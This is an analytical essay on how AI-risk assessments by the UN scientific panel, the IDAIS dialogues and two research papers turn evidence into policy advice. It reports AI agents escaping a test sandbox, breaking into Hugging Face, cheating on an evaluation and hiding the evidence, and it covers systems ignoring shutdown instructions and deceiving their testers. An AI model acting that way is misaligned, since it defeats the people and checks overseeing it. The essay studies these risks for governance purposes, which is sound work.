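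Retellings of the report blurred this distinction. UN India's explainer, *AI explained*, presented the findings under the subtitle "Why the world needs to act now". Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* quoted the panel as writing that the report "finds that stronger independent evaluation, international cooperation and common standards are needed". That sentence is not in the Preliminary Report. Its style closely resembles the explainer's, so the reporter may have taken it from UN publicity.

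### The cost of being wrong

Even if a stricter panel had deleted every "should" and "needed", some philosophers of science would say that the remaining findings still depended on values. They would dispute the assumption behind Bengio's separation between describing and recommending, which is that scientists can settle what is true without consulting anybody's preferences.

Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A scientist should want much stronger evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

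Simple decision theory makes the point precise. Suppose that a panel is considering the sentence "current AI agents cannot escape their developers' control". Let $p$ be the probability that the sentence is true, $R$ the cost of false reassurance if the panel prints it and it is false, and $A$ the cost of needless alarm if the panel omits it and it is true. Printing the sentence has the lower expected cost when

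$$(1-p)R < pA, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{R}{R+A}.$$

A panel member who thinks printing a false reassurance is as bad as omitting a true one will support printing the reassurance if it is more than 50% likely to be true. A member who thinks false reassurance is 99 times worse will require a probability above 99%. If both members read the evidence as supporting 90%, they will disagree about whether to print the sentence even though they agree about the evidence.

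Reporting the 0.9 and letting readers judge for themselves how bad each possible error would be, as Richard Jeffrey proposed in 1956, still requires someone to accept that the probability is 0.9. Rudner had already pointed out that this is another hypothesis, for which the evidence may or may not be good enough. The problem is worse for loss of control, where experts have no agreed method for estimating a probability.

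In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas extended the argument to earlier stages of research. Her main example was dioxin, an industrial pollutant. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers at different times counted different numbers of cancers, because some slides were borderline. A pathologist classifying a borderline slide risks either overstating dioxin's danger by calling the slide cancerous or missing that danger by calling it benign. The totals that regulators see therefore already reflect pathologists' choices about which mistake to risk.

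AI researchers also have to judge borderline cases. When a system ignores an instruction to allow its own shutdown, someone has to read the transcript and decide whether it acted "to avoid being shut down" or because two instructions conflicted and it followed the one about finishing the task. The sentence in the table is still a finding, but it depends on a judgement about doubtful cases that researchers made before the panel cited it, and a reader of the summary cannot see how they made it.

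In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence a scientist demands, but not to replace evidence. For example, a panel member may ask for more proof before declaring AI agents safe because people could die if she is wrong, but she may not declare them dangerous just because she wants regulation.

Gregor Betz defends the older ideal of value-free science in *In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013). He argues that scientists don't have to accept or reject a bold claim, because they can weaken it until nobody could reasonably doubt it, for example by giving a range or writing that they cannot rule something out. Once the chance of error is negligible, the consequences of an error no longer affect the decision to accept the claim.

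The panel's treatment of the economy is a good example of describing without recommending. The members report estimates that range from under 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. Forecasters disagree because they assume different things about the technology and how fast firms will adopt it. The members conclude only that scientists cannot yet tell whether gains on single tasks will add up across an economy. Optimists and pessimists could both accept that conclusion without considering what happens if they are wrong.

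However, the method leaves out information. The members write that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". That is almost certainly true, but it would also have been true of much weaker systems several years ago. A minister deciding whether to allow agents into a hospital network needs to know how often they disobey and how much damage they do, and any useful estimate of either could be wrong.

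Hedging also doesn't settle which of the many defensible claims to include. The claims that the gap between capabilities and risk management may lead to catastrophe and that it may not are both true. The members included the first, presumably because they thought readers would lose more by overlooking it. Betz could fairly answer that his ideal governs what a claim asserts, not which claims a scientist chooses to make. That defends each sentence individually, but it doesn't make a two-and-a-half-page summary value-free, and the summary guides a minister's attention.

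### The September brief

The panel had to make such choices quickly in its first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026 as world leaders gathered in New York. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the agents were "cheating" on an evaluation, a goal nobody had given them, and went to extreme lengths to hide the evidence.

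The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers two interpretations. The "default" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. The "more insidious and grave concern" is that companies' current training methods can produce agents that pursue goals nobody gave them, deliberately break safety rules and hide what they did. Someone who accepts only the default will repair the network, while someone who takes the graver concern seriously will also question how companies train their agents. Bengio's statement in the press release is about the graver concern. If he gives it more attention because it would be worse if true, he is doing what Rudner thought scientists could not avoid. The panel at least presents both interpretations, so readers can weigh the errors differently.

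The brief also hedges carefully. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat uncertainty about one as evidence that the systems will stay controllable. This is close to what Betz recommends, and it stops readers on either side from using the uncertainty as an argument.

The brief and its coverage separated describing from recommending less clearly. In the brief, the members write that the incident shows why several layers of safeguards "need to be combined", which is conditional advice that doesn't state its aim. In the press release, panel member Qinghua Lu says that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), a Global Issues story, then presented the brief as an appeal. Nobody badly misrepresented the source, but each writer supplied a little more of an aim that almost all readers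 share.

### Mapping the paths instead

Ottmar Edenhofer, an economist who co-chaired the IPCC's working group on cutting emissions, and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch think that assessors should stop trying to keep values out of their assessments. In *Cartography of Pathways* (2015), they propose that scientists map the policy options and leave the choice to governments. Assessors would take several policy paths, each reflecting different aims, and work out the costs, side effects and risks of each. Policymakers and the public would then compare the paths and might change their aims as a result, since people often learn what they want by seeing what they would have to give up for it.

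Edenhofer's working group had done some of this in 2014, when it compared ways of keeping warming to about 2°C without certain technologies. Giving up carbon capture and storage raised the cost by 138% in the median model run, and phasing out nuclear power raised it by about 7%. A government that dislikes nuclear power can learn from this that phasing it out would add fairly little to the cost, without being told whether to do so.

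In *Inductive Risk, Deferred Decisions, and Climate Science Advising* (2017), Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown object that scientists cannot leave every value judgement for policymakers to make later, as both mapping and hedging try to do. Building a single path requires many choices about models, data and which side effects to count. Many of these choices depend on one another, and policymakers lack the time and training to review them. In a companion paper, Havstad and Brown doubt that the IPCC can be both as relevant and as neutral as it promises.

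They are right that no map is free of values, so Bengio's "clean separation" overstates what any AI assessment can achieve. But their argument is a weaker objection to mapping itself. A reader shown three paths can at least ask why the assessors left out a fourth, while a reader shown only one may not notice that anyone made a choice. The rule against prescribing also survives in a narrower form. Assessors may let how harmful an error would be influence how much evidence they demand, provided they say so, but they leave the choice of aims to governments.

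The Preliminary Report includes a table comparing four degrees of openness in AI development. With proprietary models, outsiders have no control and the developer has the most power to prevent misuse, though the panel's members judge even that power "currently insufficient". Once a developer publishes the weights, outsiders gain a medium degree of control and the developer loses almost all power to prevent misuse. Further openness gives outsiders still more control. The members don't say which column is best. A country that fears dependence on foreign companies and one that fears AI-assisted cyberattacks can both use the table, but they will probably choose different columns.

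The same approach would suit the Al Jazeera reporter's question. Assessors could compare leaving pre-release tests to developers, giving them to national institutes and creating an international body to run them. For each option, they could estimate the delay, the cost, who would see confidential information and which dangers the testers would probably miss. They could repeat the comparison for a future in which AI progress stalls and one in which it accelerates, since Bengio said at the same press conference that decisions should be robust to both.

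Most of those cells would be nearly empty today. Climate economists can express many of a policy's consequences in tonnes, degrees and dollars, and they have had decades to build models that connect them. AI researchers have no comparable units for a loss of oversight or for an attack that a safeguard prevented. A minister would still learn more from a map with its gaps marked than from the statement that she needs good governance, because she would see her options and which of them nobody had studied. The panel could begin such a map in its planned thematic brief on governance instruments and how to evaluate their effectiveness.

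## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and their calls for action

Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) end each meeting by signing a text that sets out an agreed course of action, which members of the UN panel may not do. Some twenty to thirty people attend, most of them scientists from China and the West, and they meet for two to four days. Bengio convened the first meeting in October 2023 with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), they aimed to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare for cooperation against the worst outcomes, including human extinction.

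The Safe AI Forum, an American non-profit, runs the series. The Forum began as a project of FAR.AI, a research organisation, and became independent in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, states that the Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. Some signatories, however, work for AI companies, including Anthropic, ByteDance and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

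The scientists usually draft the statement first and then present it to people with power. In Beijing, they spent the second day with senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). In Venice, a group of policymakers joined later in the meeting. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, arrived then and also signed the statement, which others had probably already written.

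### Five statements

The 19 people who signed the first statement, at Ditchley Park near Oxford, based it on the belief that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the statement in English and Chinese, and the Chinese version has "will" instead of "may" in this sentence. The signatories wanted governments to register models above a capability threshold, monitor large data centres and require independent audits of frontier developers. They also wanted red lines that would trigger the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies, but they didn't specify what the red lines were. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the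 same proportion.

In March 2024, 24 people signed an IDAIS statement in Beijing. They claimed that unsafe AI may pose catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes", and they specified the red lines that the Ditchley statement had lacked. They dropped Ditchley's shutdown rule, but suggested another form of pressure, which was to make a country's access to global markets depend on an international audit of its AI regulations.

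The organisers list 31 names for the Venice dialogue in September 2024, although they give 33 in labels elsewhere on their pages. The signatories wrote that nobody had yet developed the science needed to control advanced AI, and they called AI safety a "global public good". Economists use "public good" for something that nobody can be kept from enjoying and that one person's use doesn't diminish. Preventing a worldwide catastrophe fits that definition well, but a safety technique that a company can keep secret fits it less well. Six months later, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025) was still assessing whether the framework was useful.

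The Venice signatories mainly addressed states, asking them to set up national authorities for AI incidents and an international body to bring those authorities together. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who signed the first four statements, explained the need in a New York Times report reposted by Portside. If researchers found models starting to improve themselves, she asked, "who are you going to call?" The signatories also wanted developers to prove their systems safe, and governments and philanthropists to fund research into verification, or ways for a state to check safety claims made by a developer or another state.

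In July 2025, the 32 signatories in Shanghai made a stronger claim about the present, writing that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Bengio signed this statement about half a year before he and colleagues judged the evidence on loss of control inconclusive. The two positions are compatible because a model can get around a safety measure in an experiment without being able to escape control in the real world. But someone who read only the Shanghai statement would probably be more worried.

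The organisers summarise the Shanghai requests as safety assurance from developers, research into systems that are safe by design, and verifiable global red lines. The Global Call for AI Red Lines also demanded such red lines two months later.

The fifth meeting took place in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University published the statement without a count of signatories. The signatories' central finding is a forecast that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" will gain certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They then list a dozen priorities for preventing AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological attacks. They also say the United States and China have a particular responsibility, whereas the Ditchley signatories wrote only of "leading AI nations".

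For each statement, the table shows how the request closest to an instruction scores on the four marks of guidance (actor, act, threshold and date).

| Meeting | Signatories | Most specific request | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | 19 | Leading developers spend at least a third of AI R&D on safety | Actor, act, threshold |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | Developers and government funders do the same | Actor, act, threshold |
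| Venice, September 2024 | 31 | Developers submit a safety case before deploying models above "specified thresholds" | Actor, act |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | Developers of advanced models evaluate them for safety and monitor them before and after release | Actor, act |
| London, April 2026 | Not published with the text | Governments and developers set cyber thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release | Actor, act |

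By this measure the requests became less specific. In Venice, the one-third figure became "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, and in London it became "sustained investment". None of the requests in the table has a date.

However, the score does not capture an improvement in the requested acts. The London signatories want developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of training data, and governments to make the screening of DNA orders mandatory. Either request is specific enough for an official to assign to a department. The equivalent at Ditchley Park was a call for "immense research progress". The signatories have become more specific about what to do, but not about how much or by when.

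Unlike the requests, the London forecast includes a date. It should be possible to check by the spring of 2027 whether it came true, although people may disagree about what counts as "state-level".

### The Beijing red lines and what a regulator would measure

The five red lines cover replication, power, weapons, cyberattacks and deception.

- **Autonomous replication or improvement.** No system should have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself unless humans explicitly approve and help. Building a new system that is at least as capable also counts.
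- **Power seeking.** No system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Assisting weapon development.** No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- **Cyberattacks.** No system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
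- **Deception.** No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception concern what a system can do, so a regulator could in principle test for these abilities before release. They also rule out a system that has one of these abilities but never uses it. The red line on power seeking concerns behaviour, and a test can only show how a system behaves while it is being tested. The other red lines depend on the one on deception, because a model that can fool its testers could pass every other test.

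Suppose that a regulator wants to know whether a new model crosses the cyberattack line. She first has to decide what "able to" means. A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts will probably fail all of ten test runs. But somebody who makes 100 independent attempts has a chance of

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100} \approx 0.63$$

of succeeding at least once. She therefore needs to measure a success rate and estimate how many attempts a real attacker could afford. She must also choose whether to test with the developer's safeguards on or off. The results with safeguards on tell her roughly what an ordinary customer could do, and the results with them off are closer to what a thief could do with the model's weights.

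Then she has to define "autonomously", and decide whether it covers an attack in which a person picks the target and types one instruction, and the model does everything else. If any instruction disqualifies an attack, hardly any criminal use of AI would cross the line. If one instruction is allowed, she has to decide how much more help is too much, perhaps by counting the hours of skilled labour the attack still needs.

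The financial part is harder, because nobody loses money in a simulated network. She would have to estimate what the same attack would cost a real bank, which depends on the bank's defences and how quickly it recovers. For "equivalent harm" she would also need a way to convert harms such as a day without a working hospital into money. The Beijing signatories give no figure for any of this.

The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 shows why it matters that the Beijing statement gives no figure for "serious" losses. OpenAI's agents attacked the company although nobody had given them that goal, so they acted autonomously on almost any reading. Whether they crossed the Beijing line depends on the size of the losses and on where "serious" begins. The World Economic Forum (2025), which cites the Beijing statement, gives "breaking into computer systems" as an example of a red line. The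 agents clearly crossed that one. A security firm's tool that breaks into a client's network with permission would cross it too, but a regulator could fix that by adding "without permission" to the wording.

The Beijing signatories asked for methods to "operationalize" their red lines before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing one. Two years later, the London signatories did not mention red lines. They wrote that frontier systems could already find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. They asked developers to give trusted defenders early access and to check the identity of other users, rather than demanding that no system have such abilities.

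This is quite a large change, because a red line forbids an ability whatever its benefits, while controlled access is a way of keeping them. Controlled access may be the sensible response once the ability exists, because defenders can use the same models to repair their software. But the London signatories don't say whether they think any system has crossed the Beijing line, or whether they still want that line.

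### Proving safety to domestic authorities

The Ditchley signatories had already asked developers to show, "to regulators' satisfaction", that their systems would not cross red lines. The Chinese version is again stronger, because developers must do this to obtain the regulator's approval, which sounds like a licence. In Venice the signatories tried to work out what such a demonstration would involve. Their Safety Assurance Framework, as IDAIS published it, runs roughly as follows:

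1. Somebody (the signatories write "we") sets early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line.
2. Developers test their models regularly, and a model below the thresholds needs only limited testing.
3. For a model above them, the developer submits a safety case. States could require independent experts to approve it before further training or deployment.
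4. Outside auditors get enough access to the developer's staff, systems and records to verify its claims.
5. Monitoring continues after release, and automatic checks shut the model down if someone operates it outside the conditions that the safety case assumed.

An authority applying this would need to know how far below a red line to set the warning threshold. The gap has to allow for progress between tests and for abilities that testers fail to bring out. If the gap is too small, the warning will come too late, and if it is too large, the authority will spend its time on harmless models.

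It would also have to judge a claim that a model does not cross a red line. To be 95% confident from testing alone that the model crosses the line in fewer than one task in a million, it would need about three million tasks in a row without a crossing, which is the number $n$ at which $(1-10^{-6})^{n}$ falls to 0.05. Even then, the result holds only if the test tasks resemble real ones and the model behaves the same when it recognises a test.

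The signatories accept that testing is not enough, writing that it gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model. They therefore want developers of the most advanced systems to provide a safety case, which can also draw on the system's design and on how the company is run. But they had already written that the science for controlling such systems did not exist, so by their own account nobody yet knows how to provide the proof they are asking for.

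People could sign this statement for different reasons. Russell said after the first meeting that developers who cannot demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." On his reading, the framework would halt work above the thresholds until the science advanced enough to demonstrate safety. A more optimistic signatory could expect authorities to accept the best analysis available and approve most systems. The statement is compatible with both views because it doesn't specify how much risk an authority may accept. It is also unclear who has to be convinced. The developer must demonstrate safety to "domestic authorities", but the definition of a safety case refers to convincing "the scientific community", which might well disagree with the authorities.

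The signatories place the burden of proof on developers. When evidence is scarce, who bears that burden largely determines which models go ahead. Nearly every model would go ahead if an authority had to prove danger before stopping it, but few of the most capable ones would if developers had to prove safety. The signatories would rather hold back some safe systems than release a dangerous one. They are openly making the kind of judgement that Rudner thought scientists could not avoid.

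Keeping oversight domestic probably made the framework easier to accept, since no country would have to submit its companies to foreign inspectors. But a lenient authority could approve anything, so the signatories want states to recognise one another's frameworks. They also hope that verification research will let one state check another's compliance without learning its secrets. Until those methods exist, the United States and China would largely have to trust each other's regulators.

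### What a small private meeting buys

Diplomats call meetings like these Track 2 dialogues. Private individuals from rival countries talk without representing their governments, whereas in Track 1 officials negotiate. Because no government has to approve the result, Chinese and Western scientists can sign the same statements even when relations between their countries are poor. Silicon UK reported that Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who attended the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" there on AI safety and the red lines.

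Some of that agreement comes from who attends. The organisers invite the participants, and someone who travels to a meeting about extreme risks from AI probably takes those risks seriously already. The lists IDAIS published for its first four meetings contain 106 signatures but only 58 different people, six of whom appear on all four lists. The Venice signatories include four staff members of the Safe AI Forum, the head of FAR.AI (its parent at the time) and the president of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the meeting. No one on the four lists gives OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta as an employer. The lists also don't show whether anyone attended but declined to sign.

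The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) makes a weaker claim than a signed statement would. It warns that its red lines "do not represent full consensus among participants" and only gathered notable support. Readers learn less about who supports each line, but the organisers could include ideas that some participants disliked.

The Athens participants also discussed lethal autonomous weapons and human rights, neither of which the Beijing list includes as a separate item. The London signatories addressed only attacks by non-state actors, leaving out cyberattacks by governments. The Chinese or American government might be accused of wrongdoing on any of these missing subjects. The omissions may be a coincidence, since IDAIS concentrates on extreme risks and the Beijing list is explicitly incomplete. But I would guess that the two sides agree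 more easily when neither government is at fault.

The meetings are unofficial, but some participants work for governments or state institutes. The Financial Times, as quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, took the presence of Chinese officials in Beijing as a signal of "tacit official endorsement". An official of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority signed the statement in Venice, and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, signed the one in Shanghai.

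None of these people can commit a government, and governments have other priorities. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that China's leaders had signalled concern about AI safety but that their immediate priority was innovation for economic growth. It also pointed to the American administration's emphasis on opportunity and to hawkish attitudes in both countries. People may also use the same terms to mean different things. When Xi Jinping spoke publicly about loss of control of AI in 2026, DigiChina's *Forum* found it unclear whether he meant the risks that concern safety researchers.

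The Beijing signatories cited the Cold War as an encouraging precedent, writing that scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe. A commenter on the Slashdot page objected that countries cooperated out of self-interest, because those with nuclear weapons wanted to keep them from everyone else. If he is right, the London statement has better prospects than the Beijing one. The United States and China both gain if terrorists cannot get state-level cyber weapons, whereas a red line would also take abilities away from their own companies.

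The organisers have never claimed to bind anyone, and they measure success by influence. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Ya-Qin Zhang said that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a source for their policies and regulations, but he did not name a regulation. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, credits the Ditchley and Beijing statements with informing later official negotiations. The ITU's view is more independent because Zhang is one of the conveners. However, a government can draw on a statement without accepting its recommendations.

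## Two scientific papers that argue from evidence to policy

The IDAIS statements are short and mostly give conclusions. The reasoning behind similar conclusions is easier to find in two longer papers, from 2024 and 2026, whose authors include several IDAIS signatories. Both start with evidence about AI and end with advice to governments, so a reader can look for where the argument goes beyond the evidence.

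### The 2024 paper in *Science*

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) calls for much more safety research and much stricter government oversight. It appeared as a preprint in October 2023, and *Science* published the final version on 20 May 2024. Most of the 25 authors are computer scientists, but the group also includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who died before the final version was published. Four worked at Chinese universities. None listed a frontier AI company as an employer, though Jeff Clune was advising Google DeepMind and Anca Dragan joined it after the manuscript was written.

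The abstract describes the work as a "short consensus paper" but also notes "a lack of consensus" about how extreme risks arise and how to manage them, so the consensus must be among the paper's 25 authors rather than across the field. The paper has no disclaimer like the one in the International AI Safety Report, so presumably each author accepted the whole text.

They argue that companies are racing to build AI systems that can pursue goals on their own, and that nobody knows how to give such a system the intended goal. The rewards used in training capture the designers' intentions imperfectly, and the training data never cover every situation. A capable system with the wrong goal might win people's trust, acquire money and copy itself to other servers to avoid human intervention. The paper also describes how people could lose control without any scheming by the AI. Companies and armies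 that pay people to check AI decisions may lose to rivals who don't, so they gradually hand over control.

Parts of the paper are now dated. Its best example of autonomy was GPT-4, which developers had adapted to browse the web and run chemistry experiments. The authors worried that future systems would exploit security vulnerabilities, and by the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents had exploited some at Hugging Face.

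Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications deal with safety, to show how little work goes into it. The estimate is a rough guide to what companies spend on safety, because it counts papers and companies don't publish all their research. They ask large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use, the same share that the IDAIS signatories requested at Ditchley Park. The publisher's press release, in Scimex's *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*, shortened this to a third of "their budgets", which would be a far larger sum.

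The requests to governments are more detailed than anything in the IDAIS statements. Under these proposals, regulators would mandate incident reporting and whistleblower protection, register frontier systems and monitor the use of supercomputers. Developers would have to submit safety cases and let outside auditors work on site from the start of a model's development, with permission to retrain the model to see what it can do. Strict rules would take effect automatically when AI reached certain capability milestones, and would relax if progress slowed. Governments would also be ready to license or stop the development of exceptionally capable systems.

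The paper urged governments to act quickly. In a press release from the University of Oxford (2024), issued just before an international AI summit in Seoul, one expert said there were "more regulations on sandwich shops than there are on AI companies". Governments and companies have since done some of what the paper called for. For example, HotNews' *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted independent evaluators.

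| Request | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| A third of AI research budgets for safety | Unmet, as far as public figures show |
| Whistleblower protection and incident reporting | Partly met: a Californian law of 2025 requires both |
| Registration of frontier systems | Partly met: developers must notify the European Commission of models above a computing threshold |
| Outside auditors with deep access | Partly met: Anthropic and OpenAI accept evaluators voluntarily |
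| Safety cases | Partly met: the EU's voluntary code of practice asks developers to justify the risks they accept |
| "If-then" commitments by companies to take set measures if a model shows a dangerous ability | Met in form: 16 companies made such promises in Seoul in May 2024 |
| Readiness to license or halt development | Largely unmet: no Western government licenses frontier development |

The paper may not have caused any of this. The companies made their promises in Seoul the day after it appeared in *Science*, so they must have been preparing those promises already, although the preprint had been available for seven months.

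### The 2026 paper on automated AI research

The *Science* paper briefly mentions that progress in AI makes further progress faster. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, published by Chan, Winter and 20 colleagues on 28 September 2026, is entirely about this possibility. An "intelligence explosion" here means that AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances take months or less. The paper concentrates on software because a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, whereas a new chip factory takes years to build.

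Their evidence that AI already does much of this work comes largely from the companies. Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. It also reports that the share of research and development work AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the paper's authors, co-wrote the source for the first figure. The figure may be right, but outsiders cannot easily check it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that evidence on this kind of automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

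Chan and colleagues also list contrary results. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days. Models that do well on benchmarks don't always make people more productive. An automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, but Chan and colleagues note that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference.

The step from automation to an explosion depends on two opposing effects. More research labour produces discoveries faster, but discoveries get harder once researchers have made the easy ones. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software and $E$ the amount of research labour. The authors assume that

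$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ measures how much extra labour helps and $\beta$ how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so $E = kA$ for some constant $k$. The growth rate of $A$ is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. If $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If it is below 1, progress slows.

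They set $\lambda$ to 1.40 and $\beta$ to 1.01, the averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three subfields of AI research. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after about 17 months, so progress that would take a year at today's speed takes about five weeks.

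A footnote describes much of the uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of $r$ are between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values at which there would be no explosion. If $r$ were 0.73 and $\beta$ were still 1.01, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the last. The estimates also come from a period when computing power was growing fast, so some gains attributed to software may have come from hardware, which would make the estimates too high. But they mostly leave out improvements that developers make to a model after its main training, which could make them too low.

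The calculation also ignores bottlenecks. On the limited data available, a software explosion appears impossible if the computing power needed for experiments has to grow in step with the largest training runs, and nobody knows whether it does. Training time is another bottleneck, since a run can take three months or more. In the 17-month calculation, the third doubling of software quality takes only about 2.6 months, so developers would have to improve their systems faster than they can now train a new one. The paper argues that companies can keep improving a model after training, but admits it is unclear how far this can go.

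The evidence on tasks that resist automation is theoretical and comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 economic model by two of the paper's authors, Tom Davidson and Anton Korinek, and two colleagues. They derive a condition under which growth becomes explosive. Economists can use the model to identify what to measure, but the measurements still have to be made.

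Chan and colleagues conclude that there is a "coherent pathway" to an intelligence explosion that is consistent with the evidence, and that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to start one. That seems about right. Their abstract is bolder about the first step, predicting that AI will take over most AI research within a few years. In the body, they base this partly on "tentative extrapolations" of the length of tasks that AI can complete. Olson (2026) went further in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reporting them as saying that self-improving models "will create" one, although he wrote later in the article that they consider it far from certain. Researchers outside the group are divided about whether an explosion can happen at all, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

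The paper describes three dangers. Risks could grow faster than society can respond. For example, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves while people have to manufacture and administer vaccines. Humans could also lose the opportunity and the expertise to oversee AI research. Finally, a company or state could turn a small lead into a decisive one, leaving the other institutions that normally check its power unable to do so.

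### Three priorities and a list of examples

The paper says policymakers urgently need to find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways of steering and constraining an explosion, and prepare society for its effects. It presents most of its more specific proposals as options. The policy section says six times that policymakers or countries should "consider" something, usually followed by a list of possible measures.

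Under the first priority, governments should consider requiring companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast it is progressing and how they oversee it. Governments could also require independent parties to evaluate AI systems before a company uses them internally, or place auditors inside the company, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places inspectors at power plants. Options under the second priority include isolated computer networks for risky experiments, tools for pausing particular research workloads in data centres, and methods of verifying an international agreement to slow down. Options under the third include emergency plans and better medical defences against AI-designed pathogens.

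Some of these measures, such as a limit on the speed of progress, are far from being recommendations. The paper says that policymakers should consider setting requirements for continued development, and gives safety measures, broader consultation and limits on how much capabilities can increase in a given period as examples. The official summary, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, lists "setting a speed limit on capabilities growth" as one of several ways to pursue an urgent priority. A minister who reads only the summary could easily think that the 22 authors want a speed limit, which they may, but the paper doesn't commit them to one.

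Of the four marks of guidance, the paper's reporting proposal has an actor, though only "policymakers", and a fairly clear act. Its threshold is vague. The paper says the strongest requirements should apply to companies at the frontier of automated research or above "some meaningful threshold", and it leaves the trade-offs in setting that threshold to policymakers. The proposal has no date. The *Science* paper specified no capability milestones either, but it did say that regulators "can and should require" access for auditors, and it gave a figure for safety spending.

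The lack of a threshold matters more in 2026 because the paper recommends that governments prepare measures now and activate them as evidence emerges. That requires some sign that an explosion has started, but the paper notes in a footnote that defining one precisely "is tricky and remains an area for future work". Officials could therefore have an emergency plan ready without knowing when to use it.

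The repeated "such as" wording has at least two possible explanations. The authors may not have agreed on particular measures, which would be unsurprising because they include senior staff of the companies they want governments to supervise. Or they may have agreed that nobody knows enough to choose yet. They do warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except the one it favours. They have published no account of the drafting, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

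### Two recommendations taken apart

The *Science* authors' best-known request is for a third of research budgets. Written out in full, the argument is something like this:

1. Companies are building increasingly autonomous AI systems, and nobody knows how to make them reliably safe. (Finding)
2. These problems are unlikely to go away by themselves as the systems improve. (Forecast, based on findings about existing models)
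3. Only 1–3% of AI publications deal with safety. (Finding)
4. More research would make AI safer, and would do so in time. (Judgement of feasibility)
5. Being unprepared would cost far more than preparing too early. (Part forecast, part value judgement)
6. A third of the budget is roughly the right amount. (Judgement of value and feasibility)
7. So companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

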